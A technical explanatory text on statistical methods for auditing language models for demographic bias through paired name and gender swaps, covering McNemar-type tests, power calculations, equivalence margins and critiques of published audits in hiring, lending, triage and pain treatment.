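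The correction is to compare the observed range across six groups with the range that noise alone would produce across six scores. Morla and colleagues estimated the noise range from repeated runs and divided the observed range by it. Before the correction, 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt appeared to exceed the noise. Afterwards only ten did, and in several of those, the model's repeated runs were so similar that the estimated noise was close to zero.

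Morla and colleagues also ran a permutation test that shuffles the six group labels within each profile. Their test statistic was the range of the six group averages, which grows if the same group keeps scoring low. A test based on the average range within profiles would always give p = 1, because shuffling cannot change a profile's highest or lowest score.

This test was significant in four of 34 combinations, all in hiring. That count is after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. In all four, names suggesting white men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. None of the four had a range larger than the noise, because a small but consistent shift barely widens the range. Two other combinations had ranges clearly above the noise but no consistent order of groups.

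These four findings need some caution. The number rises to six if the correction also counts tests on overlapping data, as the original plan specified, and falls to three under a stricter method. The permutation test shows that the groups differ but not which one is responsible, and picking out the lowest of the six groups afterwards does not control the error rate. Names are a second source of clustering. Each group had only five names, reused across profiles, so one unusual name could look like an effect of race or gender. Solving that would require more names rather than more profiles.

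### When the answer is not yes or no

Suppose a screening model can interview an applicant, put the application on hold or reject it:

| | B: interview | B: hold | B: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: interview** | 300 | 24 | 4 | 328 |
| **A: hold** | 8 | 228 | 8 | 244 |
| **A: reject** | 4 | 24 | 400 | 428 |
| **Total** | 312 | 276 | 412 | 1,000 |

If an auditor counts only an interview as favourable, b = 28 and c = 12, giving an odds ratio of 2.3 in favour of A. If a hold also counts as favourable, b = 12 and c = 28, giving an odds ratio of 0.43 in favour of B. Both results have an asymptotic p-value of 0.011. Counting which name got the better outcome in each pair gives 36 to 36, which indicates no bias. However, name A gets more interviews, more rejections and fewer holds than name B.

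The Stuart–Maxwell test avoids the choice by comparing all the row and column totals at once. Its statistic is dᵀV⁻¹d. The vector d holds the differences between the row and column totals for every category except one, here +16 for interviews and +16 for rejections. V is the estimated covariance matrix of those differences. Each diagonal entry of V is the category's row total plus its column total, minus twice its count on the table's diagonal, which gives 40 for both categories. Each off-diagonal entry is the negative of the number of pairs that moved between the two categories in either direction, here −8. The statistic is 16.0. The degrees of freedom equal the number of categories minus one, here 2, so p = 0.0003. With two categories, the test is the McNemar test.

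Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, applied it to a before-and-after comparison instead of a swap. One model described a photograph, another drew a new picture from the description, and the first model then labelled the apparent age, gender and ethnicity in the new picture. Among happy faces in one data set, the share of women rose from 59% to 92%.

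Like McNemar's test, the Stuart–Maxwell test misses changes in opposite directions that cancel out. For pictures of household activities, the gender totals did not change, so the statistic was zero. Yet the labels before and after the swap agreed little better than chance, with a Cohen's κ of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement. An auditor should therefore also report the share of all pairs that changed category.

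If the decision depends on a cut-off, the auditor should choose it before seeing the results. Relins and colleagues had three labels, "positive", "inconclusive" and "negative", and combined the first two. That is reasonable for a screening tool that sends doubtful cases to a person, but combining the last two would also have been reasonable and could have given different results. A score from 0 to 100 allows far more cut-offs, and an auditor who tries several has to correct for all of them, including those that showed no bias.

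For an ordered scale, the auditor can also analyse the average shift. Saravi and colleagues did this and found no shift larger than 6% of one category. The method needs no cut-off, but it gives the step from a "good" to a "fair" prognosis the same weight as the step from "poor" to "hopeless".

### Testing hundreds of swaps

Automated audits can test so many attributes that chance findings become almost certain. With 100 independent tests of swaps that have no effect, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 99.4%. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The running example's exact p-value of 0.023 would still be significant if the auditor had tested two swaps, but not three. For 100 swaps, the threshold is 0.0005. An exact test needs at least 12 discordant pairs to reach it, even if all of them go the same way.

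Arcuschin and colleagues used this correction when searching for biases that models do not mention in their reasoning. For each of seven models and three tasks, their system proposed attributes after reading 30 inputs, and they applied the McNemar test to each attribute's discordant pairs. They usually tested 30 to 190 attributes per model, which put the threshold between 0.0003 and 0.0016. They discarded an attribute if the model gave it as a reason in more than 30% of the discordant pairs.

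To save money, they tested in stages, starting with about 200 inputs and using more at each stage. Checking the results repeatedly creates its own false alarms, because a random fluctuation only has to cross the threshold once. Five equally spaced checks at the 5% level give a false-alarm rate of about 14%. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore used O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, which are extremely strict early on:

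αₛ = 2[1 − Φ(z/√t)].

Here t is the share of the inputs used so far, z is the number of standard errors needed at the end, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the final threshold is 0.001, z is 3.29. The threshold is then about five in a hundred billion after a quarter of the inputs and about three in a million after half, so only a very strong effect stops a test early.

The researchers also stopped testing an attribute if, after at least 25 discordant pairs, simulations gave it less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. This rule only removes candidates, so it cannot add false alarms if the correction still counts the dropped attributes. Their correction did count them. Together, the two stopping rules cut the number of model calls by about a third.

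They found 52 biases, with an average size of 3.4 percentage points:

| Task | Inputs available | Sizes (points) | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 2.7 to 5.1 | For women (Claude Sonnet 4) and Black candidates (QwQ-32B) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 1.5 to 6.0 | For minority ethnicity (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 2.6 to 6.0 | For women (QwQ-32B) |

Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group. The correction applied separately to each of the 21 combinations of model and task, so roughly one combination might contain a false positive, and most of the 52 findings should hold. But the findings are not all independent. In hiring, for example, six of the attributes were different ways of changing gender on the same set of résumés.

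Arcuschin and colleagues use strict rules that suppress borderline findings, so the number of biases they report is a lower bound. They say the effect sizes should be read as lower bounds too, but effects are more likely to pass a strict threshold when they are overestimated, and stopping a test when its results look strongest also favors overestimates. In a separate check with Gemma 3 12B at temperature 0, four attributes that earlier runs had flagged shifted hiring decisions by 1.6 points on average, compared with 2.0 points for five attributes that those runs had not flagged. The different temperature may explain some of this, but the check doesn't support the claim that the published sizes are too low.

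### Why a third of the intervals include zero

Only 35 of the 52 biases (67%) have a published 95% interval that excludes zero, even though all 52 passed a test far stricter than the 5% level. This is probably because the test uses the pairing but the intervals ignore it. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for two independent samples and so treats the two versions as if they came from different applicants.

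Their published p-values make it possible to estimate what paired intervals would have been. For Claude Sonnet 4's 6.0-point preference for minority loan applicants, p is 2.7 × 10⁻¹³, which corresponds to a difference of 7.3 standard errors. One standard error is therefore 6.0/7.3 = 0.82 points. The same calculation works for the other examples:

| Bias | Difference (points) | Published interval | Interval implied by the paired test |
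|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity, loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 2.7 to 9.3 | 4.4 to 7.6 |
| Women, admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 1.0 to 7.6 | 2.1 to 6.5 |
| Spanish speakers, hiring, QwQ-32B | 4.0 | 0.3 to 7.7 | 2.4 to 5.6 |

GPT-4.1's preference for women in loan decisions is one of the results whose published interval includes zero. The estimate is 1.7 points, with an interval of −0.9 to 4.2. To pass even the loosest significance threshold, 0.0016, the difference had to be at least about 3.2 standard errors, so an interval that accounts for the pairing would be no wider than 0.6 to 2.8.

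Readers can also use the p-values to roughly estimate the discordant counts. In the first row of the table, the net difference is about 89 of 1,490 applications. A McNemar statistic of 7.3² then implies about 150 discordant pairs, split roughly 120 to 30. This gives an odds ratio of about 4, which can't be calculated from the difference of 6.0 percentage points alone.

### Comparing two models

Each p-value tests one model's discordant pairs against an even split, so finding a significant bias in one model and not in another does not show that the first is more biased. Suppose the first model's discordant pairs split 18 to 6 and the second's split 16 to 8. The exact p-values are 0.023 and 0.15, but the results would be identical if just two pairs changed direction, and the difference between the odds ratios of 3.0 and 2.0 could easily arise by chance.

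A direct comparison uses the difference between the logarithms of the odds ratios:

z = [ln(b₁/c₁) − ln(b₂/c₂)] / √(1/b₁ + 1/c₁ + 1/b₂ + 1/c₂).

For the two models above, z is 0.405/0.640 = 0.63 and p is 0.53, so there is no evidence that they differ.

*When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) makes this comparison in an experiment on group discussion. Five copies of a model discussed a false claim and then received a correction. In one version of each discussion, the software prompted the copies to look for flaws in their consensus whenever they agreed too closely. The outcome was whether the group abandoned the false claim.

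| Model | Abandoned only with the instruction | Abandoned only without it | Odds ratio | Log odds ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84 | 29 | 2.90 | 1.06 | 0.215 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 49 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.205 |

The difference between the log odds ratios is 1.13 and its standard error is √(0.215² + 0.205²) = 0.298, so z = 3.79 and p is below 0.001. On the original scale, the odds ratio for GPT-4o mini is 3.1 times that for Gemini, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.5. When any of the four counts is small, Fisher's exact test on the same two-by-two table is a better choice.

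A difference in odds ratios can also come from a difference in noise or temperature, so the net differences are worth comparing too. Here they are 17.7 and −1.0 percentage points. The gap of 18.7 points has a 95% interval of about 10 to 28, so both measures show a difference.

Clustering is again the weak point. Each model's 310 pairs came from 31 false claims, each discussed ten times with different random seeds, and Arman acknowledges that the test treats the pairs as independent. A design effect of 3.7 would reduce z from 3.79 to 1.96. With ten pairs per claim, that corresponds to an intraclass correlation of 0.30, below the median in the dental audit.

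The formula also assumes that the two models' results come from separate samples, but both models discussed the same 31 claims. A bootstrap over claims can handle both problems. Each resample draws 31 claims with replacement, keeps all of both models' discussions of each drawn claim, and recalculates the difference between the two log odds ratios.

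## How many pairs does an audit need, and when may it report no bias?

The running example reached significance with 1,000 pairs, but if the model's true rates equal the observed ones, an audit of that size has only a 69% chance of a p-value below 0.05. This chance is called the power of the test, and statisticians usually plan for 80%.

Power depends on both the net difference, δ, and the discordant-pair rate, d. For n pairs, the McNemar statistic before squaring, (b − c)/√(b + c), equals δ√n/√d. A larger net difference increases the size of the statistic, while changes that cancel each other reduce it because they raise d without changing δ.

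### Connor's formula

Connor published the usual sample-size formula in 1987. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool, gives it in this form, apart from the symbol d:

n = [z_{α/2}√d + z_β√(d − δ²)]²/δ².

n is the number of pairs, and d and δ are proportions, so 2.4% is entered as 0.024. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_{α/2} is 1.96. β is the chance of missing the effect, and z_β is 0.84 when that chance is 20% (80% power).

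For a discordant-pair rate of 2.4% and a net difference of 1.2 percentage points, the numerator is (1.96 × 0.1549 + 0.84 × 0.1545)² = 0.188. Dividing by 0.012² gives 1,306 pairs. If the rate is 9.7% and the net difference is still 1.2 percentage points, the numerator rises to 0.761 and the required number of pairs rises to 5,285.

| Discordant-pair rate | Pairs to detect 1.2 points | Pairs to detect 2 points | Pairs to detect 5 points |
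|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 1,306 | 469 | Impossible |
| 9.7% | 5,285 | 1,901 | 303 |
| 30% | 16,350 | 5,885 | 940 |

One cell is impossible because the net difference can't exceed the discordant-pair rate.

A higher discordant-pair rate raises the required number of pairs only if the net difference stays the same. If the odds ratio stays at 3 instead, the extra discordant pairs split 3 to 1 like the others, and an audit with a rate of 9.7% needs only 322 pairs. That audit and the one with 1,306 pairs would each have about 31 discordant pairs.

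Two sources appear to contradict each other because they hold different quantities fixed. *Power for McNemar's Test* (2026), a tutorial, warns that the required number of pairs grows rapidly as discordance drops, which is true for a fixed odds ratio. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, points out that a study can detect a smaller difference between two systems when they seldom disagree, which is true for a fixed number of pairs and a difference measured in percentage points.

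The tutorial also miscalculates the number of pairs needed for discordant proportions of 15% and 5%. It reports 79, but its own formula gives 157 and Connor's gives 155. Errors of a factor of two are easy to make. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, multiplied the output of unpaired calculators by one minus the correlation to adapt it to paired data. With three of the five formulas and programs tested, this gave 515 pairs when the right answer was 1,028.

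Connor's formula is for the asymptotic test, so an auditor who plans to use the exact test should increase the number of pairs by the seventh mentioned earlier. For 100 pairs with discordant proportions of 50% and 30%, Fay's software calculates 57% power for the exact test, while Connor's formula gives 61% for the asymptotic test.

Clustering and multiple testing greatly increase the number of pairs an audit needs. The design effect of 4.1 from the earlier example, with ten pairs per résumé, raises the requirement from 1,306 pairs to about 5,400. An audit that tests 100 swaps with a Bonferroni correction needs about 3,100 independent pairs for each swap.

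### Why 25 discordant pairs is not a power calculation

A simpler plan is to aim for a fixed number of discordant pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues use 25 as an illustration, so the expected number of pairs required is 25/d, where d is the discordant-pair rate. This gives 1,042 pairs at a rate of 2.4% and 258 at 9.7%.

If the auditor cares about a fixed net difference, the target falls as the discordant-pair rate rises, when it should increase. For a difference of 1.2 points, Connor's formula requires four times as many pairs at the higher discordant-pair rate, while the target requires a quarter as many. With 258 pairs, the power would be less than 10%. The target's calculation includes no effect size, significance level or power, and Bellibatlu and colleagues state that it is not a power calculation.

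Whether 25 discordant pairs are enough to detect bias depends on how unevenly they split. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a plan for testing whether language models treat Iraqi communities alike, gives the least uneven split that the exact test detects with 80% power. The odds ratios in the last column are calculated from the paper's splits.

| Discordant pairs | Smallest detectable split | Odds ratio |
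|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96 to 4 | 24 |
| 9 | 91 to 9 | 10 |
| 15 | 84 to 16 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 80 to 20 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 77 to 23 | 3.3 |

An odds ratio of 1.25, which is closer to what Gao and colleagues found in hiring, would need more than 600 discordant pairs.

Because of these figures, Alseelawi and Aljumaily enlarged their test of refusals from 30 pairs to 50 before running any model. Even so, they expect to detect only strong asymmetries. Detecting a three-to-one split takes about 30 discordant pairs, so 60% of the 50 pairs would have to be discordant.

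Every method needs an estimate of the discordant-pair rate, and a small pilot gives a poor one. When Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the instability floor on four cases, the target of 25 implied a sample of 184 cases. With sixteen cases, the implied sample was 289, and for single outcomes it ranged from 140 to 1,125. An auditor can calculate the sample size for several plausible rates, as *Power for McNemar's Test* advises, and plan for one of the higher rates if the audit aims to detect the net difference.

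### The minimum detectable effect

If the number of pairs is already fixed, the auditor can turn the question round and calculate the smallest net difference that the test would detect with 80% power. This is the minimum detectable effect:

MDE ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d/n).

With 1,000 pairs, the smallest detectable difference is 1.4 percentage points at a discordant-pair rate of 2.4% and 2.8 points at 9.7%. The *power pairedproportions* command in the statistics program Stata does a similar calculation. One of its examples has 82 pairs and a discordant-pair rate of 10.9%. The smallest detectable difference there is 10.1 points, so nearly every change would have to go the same way for the test to detect a difference.

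The running example's net difference of 1.2 points is significant even though it is below the minimum detectable effect of 1.4, because a difference only has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, which is 0.96 points here. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* also distinguishes the significance threshold from the minimum detectable effect. But a true difference between 0.96 and 1.4 points would be found more often than missed, so the paper isn't quite right that effects below the minimum detectable effect are more often missed than found.

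### What leaderboards show

Kotawala applied these calculations to public leaderboards, which rank language models by their scores on the same questions. For each pair of models, Kotawala calculated how many questions a test would need to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power, and counted the comparison as unresolved if the benchmark had fewer.

On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons were unresolved, including every gap of up to 2 points, while every gap above 5 points was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions, four of the nine comparisons between neighbours in the top ten were unresolved.

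Allowing for clustering by subject raised the MMLU-Pro count from four to six. The requirement for one comparison rose from 432 questions to 13,621 because the gap between its two models came mostly from particular subjects.

A comparison can be statistically significant and still be labelled "unresolved". Because the calculation uses the observed gap, a comparison counts as resolved only if the gap is at least 2.8 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. The running example has a p-value of 0.014 but would be unresolved, because it has 1,000 pairs and needs 1,306. Kotawala accepts that the label adds no information to a single p-value and stresses that it does not mean the two models are equal.

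The same arithmetic, including the effect of clustering, applies to two versions of an input. Pairing reduces the required sample even more in a swap test, because one model's decisions on two nearly identical inputs agree far more often than two models' answers do. Kotawala found that ignoring the pairing typically doubled the required number of questions. In the running example, ignoring it would raise the requirement from 1,306 applications to about 26,700 under each name.

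The choice of what size of gap to detect carries over less well from leaderboards to audits. Leaderboard readers want to know whether a displayed gap is real, while an auditor should plan for the smallest bias that would matter, whatever gap the data later show. A leaderboard can also list two models as tied when the result is unresolved, but an auditor who treats an unresolved swap as showing no bias has cleared a model without evidence.

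### Why a non-significant result does not clear a model

Testing the model in the running example with 500 applications instead of 1,000 lowers the power to 41%, so most audits of that size would find no significant difference. If a p-value above 0.05 counted as a pass, a company could improve its chances of passing by testing fewer applications.

To report that a bias is small, the auditor needs a test that does not support that conclusion when there is too little data. An equivalence test meets this requirement. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large in one direction or the other. The auditor then runs a one-sided test for each direction at the 5% level, and reports that the bias is small only if both tests reject the assumption. This gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence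 interval lies between minus and plus the margin.

With a margin of 2 points, the running example fails. Tango's method gives a 90% interval of 0.42 to 2.10 points, and the p-value against a true difference of 2 points is 0.069. The Wald interval's upper limit of 2.003 is closer but still above the margin.

The table compares this result with three imaginary audits, using Tango's intervals throughout:

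| Pairs | b | c | McNemar p-value | 90% interval (points) | Conclusion with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 2 | 0.65 | −1.67 to 2.83 | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | 12 | 10 | 0.67 | −0.30 to 0.51 | Any net bias is below 2 points |
| 1,000 | 18 | 6 | 0.014 | 0.42 to 2.10 | Biased towards A, perhaps by more than 2 points |
| 10,000 | 180 | 60 | Below 0.001 | 0.95 to 1.46 | Biased towards A, by less than 2 points |

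The first two audits have nearly the same p-value, but only the second supports reporting no bias beyond the margin. In the last audit, the difference is both significant and within the margin, so the auditor should report a small bias rather than no bias. None of these audits can show that the net difference is exactly zero or rule out opposite effects that cancel.

An equivalence test also needs a sample-size calculation. If the true difference is zero and the discordant-pair rate is 2.4%, about 510 pairs give an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 percentage points. At a rate of 9.7%, the same chance requires about 2,080 pairs. Halving the margin quadruples both sample sizes.

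The assumed discordant-pair rate matters here too. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) checked whether studies had tested enough items to claim that a compressed model performs as well as the original. One study had 1,838 items but needed 2,010 at the assumed rate of 13%. Across the middle half of the rates seen elsewhere, it would have needed between 1,364 and 4,328 items, so it could have been large enough or far too small.

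### Choosing a margin

The margin is a judgement about how much bias is tolerable, so no formula can supply it. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (2024) used a 2-point margin to compare models with human experts, which took 1,506 pathology reports. But with that margin, a screening model would pass even if it discriminated almost as much as the employers in the 83,000-application field experiment, where the gap was 2.1 points.

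Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. They took the margins for their equivalence tests from disparities reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, which were 0.090 points on a five-point rating and 0.067 positions in a ranking of four.

In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with White names. The 95% interval, 0.002 to 0.092, barely excluded zero, and the upper limit of the 90% interval, 0.084, was just inside the margin. For rankings, the first sample was too small and gave a bound of 0.174 positions. Vohra and Ravikiran then collected 12,000 more ranked applications, which lowered the bound to 0.052. They disclose that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first result.

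The minimum detectable effects for rankings were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage. Both are larger than the margin, so Vohra and Ravikiran do not claim to have ruled out a penalty in those fields. Their margins suit their question of whether the earlier disparities also occur in these fields. Passing such a test shows that a bias is smaller than a published one, but the bias may still be too large.

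A margin for the odds ratio should be symmetrical on the log scale, such as 0.8 to 1.25, so that swapping the names doesn't change the verdict. Since the odds ratio is θ/(1 − θ), this range corresponds to between 44.4% and 55.6% of discordant pairs favouring A. The auditor can then test θ against those two limits instead of against 50%. The manual for the statistics program SAS also describes the McNemar test with a null ratio other than 1 as a test of a single proportion.

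Such a margin requires many applications when few decisions change. If the true odds ratio is 1, showing that it is between 0.8 and 1.25 takes about 690 discordant pairs, or about 29,000 applications if 2.4% of pairs are discordant. Showing that it is between 0.5 and 2 takes about 77 discordant pairs, or about 3,200 applications.

The same net difference also corresponds to very different odds ratios:

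| Discordant-pair rate | Odds ratio at a net difference of 2 points | Net difference at an odds ratio of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 11 | 0.27 points |
| 9.7% | 1.5 | 1.1 points |
| 30% | 1.1 | 3.3 points |

With an odds-ratio margin, an erratic model could therefore pass while denying one group many more acceptances than a stable model that fails. A model that never changes a decision can't pass, because with no discordant pairs the interval runs from zero to infinity. For most audits, it is better to set the margin on the net difference and use the odds ratio to describe the direction of any remaining changes.

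### Requiring a bias to be large enough to matter

An auditor can also set a rule for when to report a bias. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, propose one for reviews of past decisions by AI models, which may happen after the provider has withdrawn the model. Under their protocol, the auditor reports a bias only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero and its lower limit exceeds a practical threshold. The protocol also requires the auditor to fix the threshold and the procedure before seeing the results and to keep the raw responses.

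If both requirements use the same interval, the second makes the first redundant, since a lower limit above 0.5 points is also above zero. The practical threshold makes the rule much stricter than a significance test. The running example's 95% interval starts at 0.26 points, so it would meet a threshold of 0.2 points but not one of 0.5. If the true difference were 1.2 points, an auditor would need about 3,800 pairs for an 80% chance of a lower limit above 0.5 points, compared with 1,306 for significance alone.

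Ku and Siddiqui let auditors consider the model's instability when setting the threshold, but only if they measure both on the same scale. An instability floor of 8.7%, for example, is not a reason to ignore a net difference of 5 points. Measuring instability also takes many runs. If a model gives the same answer 30 times in a row, the Wilson upper limit for how often it would give a different one is still 11.4%, and it takes 157 identical answers to bring that limit below 2.4%.

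When the data don't separate the effect from the model's own variability, the protocol's verdict is "inconclusive", which Ku and Siddiqui warn is not evidence of no effect. But the protocol has no rule for concluding that an effect is negligible, so even a very large audit with a difference close to zero could not support that conclusion. An auditor who wants the option of reporting a negligible effect can add an equivalence test with its own margin. With a reporting threshold of 0.5 points and an equivalence margin of 2 points, the 10,000-pair audit in the earlier table would meet both standards, and the auditor could report a bias that is large enough to matter but smaller than the margin.

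## What have audits of language models found?

Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on medical text in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*. Their models read clinic notes and label sentences that mention social circumstances, such as unemployment or a lack of transport. To check for bias, they had GPT-4 add a race and gender to 419 synthetic sentences, so that a "widower" might become a "Hispanic widower", and compared the labels before and after. The labels changed in 14.3% of pairs for a smaller model they had fine-tuned for this task, and in 21.5% for ChatGPT.

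Those rates correspond to 60 and 90 sentences. The published p-value of 0.007 matches a test for two separate samples, although both models labelled the same sentences. A McNemar test would require the number of sentences where only one model's labels changed. In the least favourable case, the two sets of changed sentences don't overlap, and comparing 90 with 60 gives p = 0.014. Any overlap would lower the p-value, so ChatGPT's labels were less stable.

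Guevara and colleagues take this as a sign that their own model is less biased, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. They report no noise baseline, and every pair compared an original sentence with an edited one. A changed label is also neither favourable nor unfavourable to anyone, so the discordant pairs can't be split into b and c.

### Gender and urgency in triage

*EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews's May 2026 audit of emergency triage, measures differences that have a clear direction. Five models each rated the urgency of 9,346 pairs whose two versions differed in the patient's gender and first name. In this table, b is the number of pairs in which the male version got the more urgent rating. The counts are calculated from the published rates and ratios, then rounded to the nearest ten.

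| Model | Rate with the swap | Rate with identity removed | b | c | b/c (95% interval) | Net difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 770 | 360 | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 630 | 470 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 490 | 440 | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 570 | 620 | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) | −0.5 |
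| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 1,960 | 2,130 | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | −1.8 |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute a discordant-pair rate below 5% to random variation. Since all five models exceeded 5%, they conclude that all five respond to gender. The rates in the third column contradict this for three of them. With the name, age and gender removed, the two texts in a pair are identical, yet DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron still rated them differently about as often as when the gender was swapped, or more often. A case without the patient's age may be harder to rate consistently, so these rates only approximate the random variation in the full cases, but there is no reason to think that the true rates are below 5%.

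The conclusion holds for Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano. Young and Matthews also checked Gemini directly by sending 500 cases twice. Two of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%) differed, which agrees with the 0.5% in the table. They did not repeat this check on the other four models.

The ratios are better evidence than the rates, because noise should produce about as many differences in one direction as in the other. DeepSeek and Gemini rated women less urgent, Nemotron rated men very slightly less urgent, and the intervals for the other two models include 1. For both DeepSeek and Gemini, the imbalance was largest for chest pain, where Gemini's ratio was 4.8. Gemini's ratio also rose with age, from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those 65 and over. All five models ran at temperature 0, so b/c is best read as a ratio of counts.

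Young and Matthews describe their ratios as substantially larger than the 2.1% difference in an earlier triage study by Guerra-Adames and colleagues, but this compares a ratio with a percentage. In percentage points, their results range from 1.8 against men to 4.4 against women, and Gemini's 1.7 is slightly smaller than the earlier figure.

An older audit, *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025), found a difference in the opposite direction. It gave seven models records from the same Boston hospital, each in twelve combinations of sex and race. After correction for multiple tests, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet rated women as significantly more urgent than men. Claude 3 Sonnet's average rating was 2.95 for men and 2.68 for women, where 1 is the most urgent level. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the difference disappeared.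 The paper reports averages and p-values but no discordant counts, so neither the discordant-pair rate nor b/c can be calculated.

### Is it the name or the gender?

The triage swap changed both name and gender, so Young and Matthews tested each change separately on DeepSeek and Gemini. One test changed only the gender, as in "Keisha, 59-year-old male". The other replaced the name with another of the same gender and race, such as "Aaliyah" for "Keisha".

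| Change | DeepSeek: rate | DeepSeek: b/c | Gemini: rate | Gemini: b/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only, same gender | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

Changing only the gender word disadvantages women in DeepSeek's predictions. About 630 changes went against the female version and 400 against the male one, which gives an odds ratio interval of roughly 1.39 to 1.78 and a net difference of 2.4 points. Changing the name to match the gender word raises the net difference to 4.4 points, perhaps because "Keisha, 59-year-old male" is a confusing description of a man. The name-only test can't show how much a woman's name matters by itself, because it never replaced a man's name with a woman's.

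Oddly, changing one detail altered more of Gemini's ratings than changing both. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and gender reinforce each other and stabilise the rating, and that the bias against women arises only from the combination. A simpler explanation is that they ran the edited cases through a different commercial service from the originals. They compared the edited cases with the original ratings, and the number of outputs shows that they did not rerun the originals on the new service. If the two services give different ratings for about 18% of cases, both single changes would produce rates close to those in the table, even if the name and gender had little effect. The differences between services would also pull b/c towards 1. The claim about Gemini's mechanism is therefore unsupported without a rerun on one service.

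A third test removed the name and gender but kept the age. DeepSeek's ratio was then 1.25, and Young and Matthews conclude that the remaining bias comes from age. But they again compared each blinded case with its original, which still stated the gender. Two blinded versions of a case would have been identical, including the age, so comparing them could not have shown any bias between men and women. The 1.25 more likely reflects the gender stated in the originals.

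Telling the models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's net difference from 1.7 points to about 0.6 but left DeepSeek's above 4. It made GPT-4.1-Nano worse, raising its discordant-pair rate from 9.9% to 38.1% and lowering its odds ratio to 0.80 (0.75 to 0.85). The model's net difference went from a negligible 0.5 points against women to about 4.2 points against men.

### A bias that came from one name

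In November 2026, Young and Matthews published an audit of pain treatment that avoids several of these problems. It covers models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families, among others. Young and Matthews varied the patient's race and sex, stating both outright in one condition and signaling them through names in the other. They paired each of seven identities with a White man, using the same case and, where the service allowed it, the same random seed. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid.

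A pilot version of the cases included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models repeated that number every time, which would have made any model look fair, so Young and Matthews removed the rating.

The first part of the audit used six cases and four models small enough to run on a workstation, with two names for each identity. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, appeared to rate everyone's pain higher than a White man's. Splitting the pairs by the White man's name tells a different story:

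| White man's name | Other patient rated higher | Other patient rated lower | Ratio | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Baker | 28 | 0 | Infinite | 7.1 to infinity |
| Todd Walsh | 8 | 6 | 1.3 | 0.41 to 4.7 |

An auditor who had used only Greg Baker would have reported an overwhelming bias against White men. The interval for Greg Baker is also far too narrow, because its 210 pairs come from comparing just 30 responses with those for seven other patients. Four responses that were one point lower than usual would produce exactly 28 changed pairs. Young and Matthews present the effect of the name as a hypothesis, which is the strongest claim that four responses can support.

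The second part used 24 configurations of 17 models and added 50 cases from Q-Pain, an older set written by a clinician. Each configuration had 150 pairs for each identity and type of cue. None of the study's 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six remained significant when the correction covered only one configuration and outcome at a time, and in all six the models gave Black patients higher pain ratings or offered them opioids more often.

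The largest of these differences in opioid offers came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on. It offered an opioid to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men, with an interval of 4.0 to 17.7. Young and Matthews don't publish b and c, but their other figures limit the possible values. b is larger than c by about 15 pairs, and the model refused White men an opioid in only about 24 pairs. So b (pairs with an offer to the Black man only) is between about 15 and 24, and c (pairs with an offer to the White man only) is between zero and about nine. The ratio of b to c is therefore at least about 2.7, and is infinite if c is zero.

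Young and Matthews conclude that the models did not reproduce the undertreatment of minority patients found in human care. Their equivalence tests support this well for pain ratings. Every difference was within one point on the ten-point scale, and on the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were within a quarter of a point.

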